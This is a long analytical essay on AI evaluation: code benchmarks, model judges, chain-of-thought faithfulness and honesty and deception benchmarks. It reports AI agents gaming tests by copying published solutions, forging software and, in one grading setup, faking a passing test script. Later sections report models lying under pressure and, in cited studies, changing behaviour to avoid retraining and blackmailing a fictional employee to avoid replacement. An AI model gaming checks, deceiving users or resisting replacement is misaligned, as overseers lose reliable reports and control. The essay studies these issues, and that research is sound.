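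METR's second comparison, from March 2026, is much stronger. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) and gave them 296 changes that five models had written for 95 tasks. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

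The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automated ones after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it.

METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which matters because that figure comes from only 47 changes. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The two differences imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests, and that maintainers would have merged about 23% before any adjustment. With those rates, a baseline in that range would still leave an adjusted difference of roughly 15 to 30 points.

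The maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests for three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the issue. The tests should have caught the last two, so the difference between passing the tests and being accepted is more than a matter of taste. METR found that changes by Claude 4 Opus were accepted little more often than those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its rejected changes had only quality problems. GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

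METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it, and METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the faults. The maintainers worked without some of their usual automatic checks. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. METR found signs that the difference was growing over time, but the evidence was weaker when it counted only the models that were the best available when they were released.

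The same maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one of 27 issues. This finding and OpenAI's audit can both be right because they measured different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests would reject some correct solution, while METR counted changes that failed the tests but that a maintainer would have merged. A change from an older model may fail an unfair test and still not be good enough to merge.

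### What happens when developers aim at the tests

A narrow measure can be a fair guide to the whole property until people try to improve their scores on it. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

When an agent writes many versions of a change and keeps the first one that passes the tests, that version may be correct, or it may have faults the tests don't cover. The longer the agent searches, the more chances it has to find either kind. Wu and colleagues cite a study of two older repair programs in which wrong changes that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Training can have a similar effect. If developers reward a model whenever its code passes, they also reward it for passing by luck or trickery, and they don't reward it for writing readable code.

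Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that measured the effect on 449 tasks. A model wrote a change, saw the results from one set of tests and revised the change. The researchers hid a second set of tests from the model. Before revision, 229 of the changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the visible tests, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden ones. After revision, 251 passed the visible tests, and 64 of those (25.5%) failed the hidden ones. For GPT-4o, the corresponding share failing the hidden tests rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

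Revision did produce some better code, raising the number of Claude's changes that passed both sets of tests from 179 to 187. But the number that passed the visible tests rose by 22, so most of the apparent improvement was false. The increases in the failure shares are small, and chance could explain part of them. Wu and colleagues also warn against assuming that every kind of revision has this effect.

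Agents also found ways to pass without solving the task. On SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the original solutions from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked GitHub, it still passed only 237 of them. Some agents forged software they needed but could not download. The old grading setup would have given full marks to an agent that left the code unchanged and replaced Python with a script that prints "PASSED". Dan and colleagues now block agents' internet access and run the tests in a clean copy of the program.

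### Why evaluators still use automated tests

Automated tests are cheap to reuse. Dan and colleagues paid 23 engineers for 404 hours to review flagged tasks, and anyone can now run the repaired benchmark on a new model without more work from those engineers. The paper's comparison of agent software alone involved 5,778 attempts at tasks. METR's maintainers reviewed 296 changes, and someone would have to pay them again to review each new model's work.

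Tests also apply the same standard to every system, whereas the 68% acceptance rate for code that projects had already merged suggests that maintainers' standards differ a good deal. On the repaired SWE-bench Pro, 11 systems solved between 87.2% and 99.4% of the tasks. On a harder subset of 51 tasks, they solved between 52.9% and 98.0%. These scores can separate weak systems from strong ones, but Dan and colleagues say that small differences among the top scores don't reflect differences in ability.

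Outsiders can also dispute a test, as they can any explicit definition. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic who audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude pointed to a test that requires a wrong answer. To pass this test, a program must report that the number 3 is in the list 5, 3.14159, 4. It would be much harder to show that a maintainer was wrong to call a change unreadable.

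How much the narrow definition matters depends on what people want the score for. A company can learn a lot about whether an update has broken its coding agent by rerunning tests that the agent used to pass. To judge how much of its programmers' work the agent could take over, the company also needs to know about the other facets and how many of them matter to its own projects. METR chose large, mature projects with high standards for documentation and style, whereas for a short script that its author will use once and delete, passing the tests may be nearly all that anyone means by good code.

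## What goes wrong when the definition is loose and a judge must fill it in?

Evaluators can't use a test suite to establish whether a summary is clear or a model is honest, so they describe the property in words and have a judge, either a person or another language model, decide whether each output fits the description. One such property is the faithfulness of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. Researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading this reasoning, which works only if it is reasonably faithful.

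A common test adds a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should acknowledge the hint. This rule is less precise than it sounds, because someone still has to decide what counts as acknowledging the hint.

### Three classifiers and one set of answers

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 498 exam questions to 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each question came with five types of hint, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. A sycophancy hint, for example, attributes the answer to a professor, and a consistency hint tells the model that it chose this answer before. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model dropped its original answer and gave the hinted one. Three classifiers then labelled the reasoning in each case as faithful or unfaithful:

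- A keyword detector searches for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested". It labelled 74.4% of the cases faithful.
- A combined classifier starts with the same patterns and passes any reasoning that matches none of them to three language models, which vote. It labelled 82.6% faithful.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. It labelled 69.7% faithful.

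For some models the difference was much larger. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the combined classifier, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth under the classifier to third under Claude. The two rankings correlate at 0.67, although with only 12 models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90.

An earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 94.8% with the combined classifier and 74.8% with Claude as the classifier. The two studies also used different prompts and different versions of the model, so the choice of classifier doesn't explain the whole difference.

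The disagreement depends heavily on the type of hint:

| Type of hint | Combined classifier: faithful | Claude: faithful | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata (answer appears in data attached to the question) | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical (answer comes from an improper source) | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader (answer appears in marking information) | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

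Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is lowest for the sycophancy hints. Of those 2,034 cases, both classifiers labelled 1,095 faithful and 54 unfaithful. The combined classifier alone labelled another 883 faithful, and Claude alone labelled 2 faithful. The combined classifier therefore labelled 1,978 cases faithful in total, and Claude labelled 1,097:

Pₒ = (1,095 + 54) / 2,034 = 0.565

Pₑ = (1,978 / 2,034) × (1,097 / 2,034) + (56 / 2,034) × (937 / 2,034) = 0.537

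κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

A split of 883 to 2 is far too lopsided for scorers who are close to guessing, which is what a kappa this low usually suggests. Given how often each classifier used the label "faithful", kappa could not have been higher than about 0.064 even without the 2 cases. Claude applied a stricter standard on the same underlying scale, and the combined classifier accepted nearly everything that Claude accepted.

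### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young traces the difference to two readings of "acknowledge". The keyword detector checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint, while Claude checks whether it presents the answer as depending on the hint. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and says it also arrives at B. The detector labels the reasoning faithful because it mentions the professor. Claude labels it unfaithful because it mentions the professor only in passing and presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer.

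Young considers both readings defensible. The experiment's design gives some support to the stricter one, since the model had chosen a different answer before it saw the hint, and B is wrong. The model's claim to have reached B through chemistry is probably misleading, but almost any change to a prompt can change a model's answer, so some of the 10,276 switches may have had nothing to do with what the hint said.

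The better definition also depends on its use, as Adcock and Collier advised for definitions in general. A mention of an answer key is enough for someone monitoring a model for signs that it has found one, but someone who wants to know why a model recommended a medical treatment needs to know what the recommendation depended on.

Young concludes that the classifiers measured different properties and that the gap between them is not measurement error. The lopsided split makes this convincing for sycophancy hints, but less so for metadata hints, where Claude alone accepted 297 cases and the combined classifier alone accepted 151. In one example, a model wrote that answer D fitted the "expected format", and Claude took this as a reference to the hidden data. No person labelled any of the cases, so we can't tell whether that was a generous reading or a mistake. The classifiers also differed in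 ways unrelated to the definition. For instance, the three voting models received at most 4,000 characters of each model's reasoning.

The changes in ranking may partly reflect which hints each model followed. A model that often followed the professor's hints would see its score drop more with Claude as the judge than a model that mostly followed grader hints, even if both wrote equally faithful reasoning about each type. Young's figures for the keyword detector are also inconsistent. The rates for individual models average 74.4%, but the rates for the five types of hint average about 82% when weighted by number of cases. The comparison between Claude and the combined classifier doesn't depend on either figure.

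All three classifiers also read only the text, so they can't detect whether the model actually used its written reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to remove the reader's judgement by defining faithfulness through the links between the prompt (P), the chain of thought (C) and the answer (A). They require three things:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning largely determines the answer, so the uncertainty that remains about the answer, H(A | C), is low.
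- Completeness: once we know the reasoning, the prompt has almost nothing to add about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning would change the answer.

A chain of thought can have one of these without the others. For example, a model might write reasoning that leads clearly to its answer but have taken the answer straight from the prompt.

Each requirement still has to be measured. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on most of the new measures. But DeepSeek scored higher on one measure of necessity, based on how far the probabilities of the possible answers shift when the model can't use its reasoning. Jia and colleagues treat this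 as a fault in the measure. They may be right, but they checked the measure against what the reasoning acknowledges, not whether the model needed the reasoning to reach its answer.

### When a rater can see two right answers

A careful reader of the professor example might find both labels reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy, meaning that the criteria allow more than one correct rating of the same item. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it can occur within a single rater. The cause may be missing context, such as not knowing who is speaking to whom, or an incomplete definition of a property such as toxicity.

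Evaluators usually validate a model judge by collecting several human ratings of each item, taking the most common rating as correct, and counting how often the model matches it. The raters normally have to pick one option even if they think two are right, and evaluators can't recover the second option from the ratings afterward.

Suppose 100 people rate an online comment. Twenty think only "toxic" is right, 50 think only "not toxic" is right, and 30 think either would be reasonable. If those 30 split evenly when forced to choose, the comment gets 35 votes for "toxic" and 65 for "not toxic". A second comment, which 35 people consider definitely toxic and 65 definitely not, gets the same votes. But a website that removes comments when at least 40% of people consider "toxic" a reasonable label should remove the first (50%) and keep the second (35%). Guerdan and colleagues prove that raters'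 views can be recovered from their votes only if the options cover every combination of views a rater might hold, for example by including a clearly defined "maybe".

Forced choices can therefore make a good judge look bad. When allowed to select every reasonable rating, a model may select the same ones as the human raters, but when forced to pick one in doubtful cases, it may pick "not toxic" where they pick "toxic". Another model may match the human raters' forced choices but differ from them on which ratings are reasonable.

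Guerdan and colleagues tested how much models differ in this respect by asking them to rate the same items twice, once by choosing one option and once by listing every reasonable option. On the fluency of summaries, some judges that had chosen "not fluent" also listed "fluent" as reasonable about 10% of the time, and others did so 53% of the time. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first among eight judges when compared with the human forced choices. Mistral Small ranked seventh on that measure but first when the judges were compared with the full sets of reasonable ratings. Claude's decisions about which comments to remove were 30% less consistent with the human ones than Mistral Small's. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 tasks and nine commercial models, and the largest loss it reports from choosing a judge in the usual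 way is 31%.

The human data in this comparison are partly hypothetical. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues modelled what people would have listed, using a range of assumptions based on how the models behaved. They also assumed that people resolve doubt in the same way for every item in a task. The experiments show that the usual validation can pick a poor judge, but not how often this has happened.

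Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option, with instructions to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Where that is impractical, evaluators can ask raters to list all reasonable ratings. Doing this for just 100 items recovered most of the benefit in the paper's experiments. A "maybe" option makes the rater's task more precise while letting the people who use the ratings decide, for their own purpose, whether a doubtful comment is toxic.

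*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of research reports, seems to support the opposite advice. It found that agreement between people and model judges rose by about 20 percentage points when it dropped the middle option, partial credit, and kept only "met" and "not met". The paper concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity and nothing useful. But some of the increase is automatic, since scorers with fewer options have fewer ways to disagree. The paper measured agreement with macro F1, which averages accuracy-like scores for each option. If the options were equally common, pure guessing would score about 0.33 with three options and 0.50 with two, a difference of 17 points, which is nearly as large as the reported improvement.

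### What model judges have made easier

Until recently, evaluators who defined a property in prose had to pay a person for every verdict. Young instead used Claude, which gave 10,276 verdicts for $48.99. A model judge also applies the same instructions to every system, which METR's maintainers could not easily promise to do. Model judges might therefore seem to let evaluators keep the full meaning of a property and still score it mechanically.

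Model judges seem to agree with human raters most when the criteria leave little to judgement. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests the values that AI agents display as they work, has separate written criteria for each task. Three psychologists scored 100 of the agents' attempts without knowing which model had made them or how the model judge had scored them. Across 1,080 criteria, the model judge gave exactly the human score 91.8% of the time.

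That agreement is high, though the figure is not corrected for chance. But the psychologists had instructions to apply each criterion as written, use only observable behaviour and not infer hidden intent. Much of what people mean by a value concerns intent. An agent that reports its own mistake because it cares about honesty may behave exactly like one that reports it because somebody is watching. The criteria are easy to apply partly because they leave out this difference.

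*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared the verdicts of three model judges with the majority view of three experts on each of 100 samples. The judges agreed with the experts 78–84% of the time on whether the work addressed the stated requirements, a fairly objective criterion, but 50–66% of the time on whether its execution was clear. GPT-5-Thinking was the closest to the experts on most criteria, but its kappa on clear execution was only 0.33. Claude 4 Sonnet had a negative kappa on some criteria, which means it agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict.

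In both projects, model judges and human experts disagreed about partly met criteria. The most common disagreement in *Agent-ValueBench* was a model giving full marks where the psychologists had given half. In the co-scientist project, the models were stricter than the experts about whether the work satisfied a criterion. Someone who reads only a model judge's final scores cannot tell whether it is more lenient or stricter than experts.

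### How detailed should the criteria be?

If judges fill the gaps in a definition differently, evaluators can try to leave fewer gaps. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* by changing the instructions to two model judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, while the human scores stayed the same. They measured agreement using Kendall's tau, which compares how two scorers order each pair of items. It is 1 if the orders match completely and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

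One set of criteria for student essays covered ideas, organisation, word choice and other facets. The researchers first gave the judges all the criteria in a single request, then asked about each criterion separately, and finally added background information and three essays that people had scored. GPT-4o's agreement with people on word choice rose from 0.439 to 0.452 with separate requests, and to 0.554 with the extra material. Llama's rose from 0.527 to 0.547 with separate requests but fell to 0.507 with the extra material. On most other essay criteria, the full set of changes helped GPT-4o significantly, while Llama's results varied with the essay question.

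Splitting a judgement into smaller ones did not reliably help. On a second task, people and models rated how well a response followed instructions, first with one overall score and then by answering a list of yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.536 for the overall scores. For the lists, it fell to 0.167 when the model answered all the questions at once, because it answered yes to nearly every question. Asking each question in a separate request raised it to 0.464. The list scores also weighted every question equally, whereas people who give an overall score may consider some failures much worse than others.

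This evidence comes from older judges and only two tasks, but the gains are easier to explain by the content of the added material than by its length. The scored essays showed GPT-4o how people had used the scale, which a longer description of good word choice might not have done. Huynh and colleagues also found that model judges generally agreed more with people on items where the people agreed with one another.

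Human raters often know conventions that the written criteria omit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives the example of essays by English learners, where "good cohesion" may mean good compared with other learners' essays. A judge given only the criteria and one essay lacks this information. In the study, judges' scores were closest to the human raters' where the description of a score referred to something visible in the text. Where its meaning seemed to depend on a wider group of texts or on the raters' habits, every language-model judge erred in the same direction. This may be due to literal reading, similar training or a tendency to avoid top marks, and the study can't separate these causes.

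### A consistent judge can still be wrong

Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that a model judge's scores for the same text can vary from run to run, in the worst cases almost arbitrarily. Evaluators can reduce this variation by averaging several runs or changing the model's settings, and they can reduce disagreement between judges by clarifying the criteria. These steps do not necessarily bring the scores closer to what people mean by the property.

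Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested the second remedy with a panel of five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They split each set of criteria into clauses, had the judges apply them to a sample of outputs, and identified the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the judges, then rewrote only those clauses, using the disputed outputs and the judges' explanations, without access to human ratings.

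The main result comes from SummEval, a collection of expert-rated news summaries. Han and Kim measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of scorers. Alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646 when the model rewrote the clauses it had picked out, but was 0.572 when it rewrote an equal number chosen at random from the other clauses. So disagreement among the judges did help to find the clauses that they read differently.

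The judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably improve. Kendall's tau changed by −0.007, with a plausible range from −0.037 to 0.021. Rewriting the random clauses led to slightly better agreement with the experts than rewriting the disputed ones, although chance could explain the difference. Han and Kim suggest that when a model clarifies an ambiguous clause, it may commit the whole panel to a reading that the human raters did not have in mind. Measuring how well the judges agree with each other would not detect this problem.

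On two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of chatbot dialogue, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. The range for SummEval is also consistent with a small improvement. The model that did the rewriting was one of the five judges, and two other judges came from the same model family. The experiment is better evidence that consensus can increase without a matching gain in accuracy than that clearer criteria never help.

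During preparations, Han and Kim found two judges agreeing on a wrong verdict. Under one criterion in the medical dataset, a response passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response made up entirely of such questions failed, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most repeatable judge on the panel, and its verdicts on the medical conversations hardly ever changed between runs.

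Judges can also agree because they all see the same misleading evidence. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, discusses tests in which an AI agent serves a simulated customer. If the simulated customer is more polite and asks more questions than real customers, the judges may all give the agent the same score, and that score may be a poor guide to how it would treat real customers. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 did not report even a measure of agreement corrected for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the field.

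Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among model judges to find the unclear clauses, then consulting a small set of human ratings, or the instructions given to the human raters, to decide what those clauses should mean. The model judges' part of this work is cheap, as all 129,770 requests in their experiment cost about $237 and took a day.

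## What is gained and lost by testing for lying in place of deception?

People can't tell from a transcript alone whether a model was trying to deceive someone. In ordinary use, deceiving means trying to make someone believe something false, so the word covers what the speaker believes and wants as well as what they say. A model's output doesn't show its beliefs or aims directly, so researchers often test for something easier to establish, such as whether the model contradicts what it says elsewhere.

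### Three definitions and one transcript

In an invented example, a company uses a model to answer customers' questions about a heat pump. The company instructs the model to help close sales and includes a test report in the instructions. According to the report, 2% of pumps fail in the first month and 12% in the first year. A customer asks how reliable the pump is, and the model replies that about 2% fail in the first year.

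The broadest definition counts any false statement. To apply it, a scorer needs only the failure records, which show that the reply is wrong. But a model that had misread the report would get the same verdict, so this definition measures accuracy at least as much as honesty.

Under the second definition, a model lies if it says something it believes is false. The scorer now has to find out what the model believed, perhaps by asking it several times what percentage of pumps fail in the first year, with no sale at stake. If it answers 12% every time, its reply to the customer contradicted its belief. Standard definitions of lying also require the speaker to intend the listener to believe the statement, so an actor reciting a false line isn't lying.

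The third definition is strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. To apply this definition, the scorer must establish why the model gave the figure, which takes more than one transcript. The scorer could ask the model the same question while posing as a customer who has already bought the pump, a customer who has read the report, and the company's own engineer. If the model answers 2% each time, a habit or a misreading explains the reply better than a plan to win the sale.

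Small changes to the example separate the definitions:

| What the model does | False statement? | Lie? | Strategic deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the figure is 12%, says 2% to win the sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misreads the report and says 2% | Yes | No | No |
| Says 2% in a training exercise that the "customer" knows is scripted | Yes | Only if the scorer ignores intent | No |
| Says, truthfully, that only 2% fail in the first month, to hide the yearly figure | No | No | Yes |

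Each definition requires more evidence than the one before, but it does not just cover a subset of the same cases. The last row shows deception without a lie, so a test for lying can miss some deception. If the test ignores intent, it can also count role-play as lying.

### How MASK measures lying

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to separate honesty from accuracy because developers were presenting tests of factual knowledge as tests of honesty. Their benchmark has 1,500 scenarios, most of them built around a claim with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The usual procedure has four steps:

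1. A prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same claim three times. For yes-or-no claims, two indirect questions check that the model's answers are consistent.
3. A model judge works out which answer, if any, each response commits to. "Some people say" commits to nothing.
4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief from the neutral prompts, and records a lie if they differ. Evasive responses and cases without a consistent belief do not count as lies.

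The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the scenarios, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. (All the models date from early 2025 or before.) Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to score lower on honesty (a correlation of −0.60). The narrower definition made this difference visible. In a test that counted only false statements, the larger models might have seemed more honest merely because they knew more.

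The honesty score is the share of scenarios in which the model did not lie, so both evasion and ignorance raise it. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lie rate, 13.1%, but gave an honest answer in only 13.9% of the scenarios. In the other 73% it was evasive or had no consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues excluded the cases without a belief, larger models still scored lower, but the correlation with size was weaker. It disappeared when they also counted a model as lying if it lied at least once in ten attempts.

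The paper's definition of lying includes the intent to make someone believe the statement, but the scoring procedure never checks for intent. Ren and colleagues tried to build intent into the scenarios, for example by leaving out obvious fiction and choosing situations in which a real audience might be misled. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in words meant to release it from any role. Its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the cases the benchmark had labelled clearly honest or clearly a lie. About two-thirds of those cases were lies, so a model that always confessed would have agreed about 67% of the time. GPT-4o did better than that, but its confessions show only that it could recognise a false statement afterwards, not that it had meant to mislead anyone.

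MASK leaves out omissions by design. Its scoring rule also leaves out misleading truths, because only a contradiction counts as a lie. If the claim were about failures in the first year, the reply about the first month would probably count as evasive, which would not lower the model's honesty score.

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test lie detectors, not to rank models by honesty. According to Smith and colleagues, its settings vary both what the model lies about and why it lies. In the Harm Pressure setting, a user asks a multiple-choice question about dangerous biology, says that the right answer would help to make a weapon, and asks for a single letter. If the model gets the question wrong but answers it correctly when the user doesn't mention a weapon, the wrong answer counts as deceptive. In another setting, a model lies about which model it is. This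 setting is useful because the prompt gives no obvious clue to the truth, so a detector that reads only the text will probably fail.

### Are these lies examples of deception?

To test whether a deception detector works, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that such examples of strategic deception are missing, and that this is the main obstacle to progress on detection.

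A scheme borrowed from research on animals separates different kinds of deception. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape alone, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player who bluffs has a belief about how the opponent will react, and would act differently if that belief changed. Only the poker player's kind of deception counts as strategic. Researchers who fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice have probably made something closer to the opossum. To recognise strategic deception, researchers have to vary what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes.

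Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a false statement is meant to deceive. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which contradicted its instructions, so MASK would label the reply dishonest. But the reply also described the agent snapping to attention and speaking in a steady voice. Because of these stage directions, Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

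They then asked several Google models whether MASK's prompts looked like prompts from real use. Most of the models found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a control set from real users. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these questions may have drawn the models' attention to signs of a test. The stage directions are better evidence because nobody had asked Gemini whether the scene was real.

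However, a false statement made in role-play can still do harm. Unlike an audience at a play, a customer talking to a company's sales assistant has not agreed to any fiction. If the company tells its model to play an enthusiastic salesperson and the model invents a failure rate, the customer is worse informed, whether or not the model "meant" it.

In Harm Pressure, the instruction to reply with one letter may explain some of the wrong answers. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then told the user it was trying to disrupt the plan. That looks more like an awkward compromise between refusing and obeying than an attempt to trick the user. Other models may behave differently, and a weaker model might intend to deceive the user but fail to hide it.

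A prompt can also change what a model believes. In an experiment inspired by the identity setting in *Liars' Bench*, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept to this identity in later questioning and was hard to convince otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they think the first prompt changed its belief about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest, and a test that compared the claim with Gemini's usual answer would wrongly record a lie.

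### Why the workarounds help only partly

One workaround is to test whether a model says things it knows are false, regardless of its intent. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues think that detecting them would also catch strategic deception, since a deceiver must be able to say false things knowingly. But a model that can lie may still deceive without lying, as the reply about the first month shows. Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions and testing those answers for falsehood, which would help in this case. If asked directly how many pumps fail in the first year, the model would have to give the real figure, lie or visibly avoid the question. The scorer would still need to know what the model believed and whether it took the situation as fiction.

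A second workaround is to use the model's written reasoning. If it includes a plan to mislead the user, researchers can label the response deceptive with little doubt. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and researchers who rely on it will label a deceptive response honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan. They also can't tell whether a detector trained on these labels has learned to recognise deception itself or only text that discusses deception.

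Researchers can also train a belief into a model, often by fine-tuning it on invented documents that treat the belief as true. They then have to check that the model really holds the belief, which is the problem they started with. The training sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible.

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents that both talk and act, because an action that contradicts a statement is better evidence of belief than a second statement. If the sales assistant tells customers that the pump rarely fails but orders replacement parts for 12% of pumps, we have some reason to think it knows the real rate. But behaviour in realistic settings has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in those settings.

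Detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but nobody can confirm it without the missing examples of strategic deception. A developer would want that confirmation before pausing a release over a detector's alarm.

There is already some evidence that detectors respond to the wrong things. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on honest material that resembled deception. The probes often labelled as deceptive such things as sarcasm, translations of a deceptive line, and answers in the character of a medieval peasant who doesn't know modern facts. Flagging sarcasm is an error for a probe meant to detect deception, though it might be correct for one meant to detect falsehood, because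 sarcasm contains false statements.

Even with the same examples, results depend on the procedure. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests a probe used with a follow-up question about whether the model had lied. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on deceptive and honest cases, ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 across ten models. The paper also describes an attempt to reproduce an earlier probe. The published method averages the scores within each answer and sets the detection threshold so that it wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, but the released code sets the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. The researchers could match the reported performance only by copying the code.

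### Scheming and the cost of a looser target

Some researchers study "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The trainers recorded impressive moments, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but had no clear account of what would count as language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later analysed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting him.

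Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, find a similar gap in research on scheming. Some studies count harmful behaviour that researchers told the model to carry out, while others count it only if the model adopts it in pursuit of a goal, or shows it with no prompting or incentive. One study of models playing chess against a strong program reported how often they "hacked" the game. Its definition included unexpected moves, because a model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so an ordinary bad move could count as hacking. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. That result could reflect a tendency to hide abilities or a tendency to follow instructions.

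They also suspect that some results sound alarming mainly because of the story around them. A model told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down may waver between the two. It might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and given information that another was better, and nobody would find that alarming.

Summerfield and colleagues count a model as deceptive only if it misleads someone with false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. This definition is stricter than counting false statements, but closer to lying than to the definition Smith and colleagues use, because it leaves out deception by true statements.

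Several researchers replied that the criticism was too sweeping. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who felt that critics were lumping his work in with weaker studies. In his experiment, models changed their behaviour to avoid retraining. Summerfield and colleagues had themselves praised its control condition and written that not every criticism applied to every paper.

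Others defended the use of extreme scenarios. Aengus Lynch led an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee who planned to replace them. He told Transformer that the team had kept closing off other options until the harmful one was the best way to reach the goal, although the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said the team had been open that this was a stress test. Both replies support the study as evidence of what a model can do under pressure, but neither addresses how often models would behave this way in ordinary use, which is what Summerfield and colleagues wanted to know. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that the experiments are a poor match for real use but still considers the findings worrying, and proposes monitoring real incidents.

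A further reply is that waiting for better evidence could be dangerous. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this risk, noting that demands for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco. They answer that early findings can justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as researchers don't present them as settled. This seems right, and it gives researchers a reason to define their terms exactly even when in a hurry. Reporting that "the model contradicted its earlier answer in 40% of trials" may be enough to justify a closer look, without any claim about the model's intentions.

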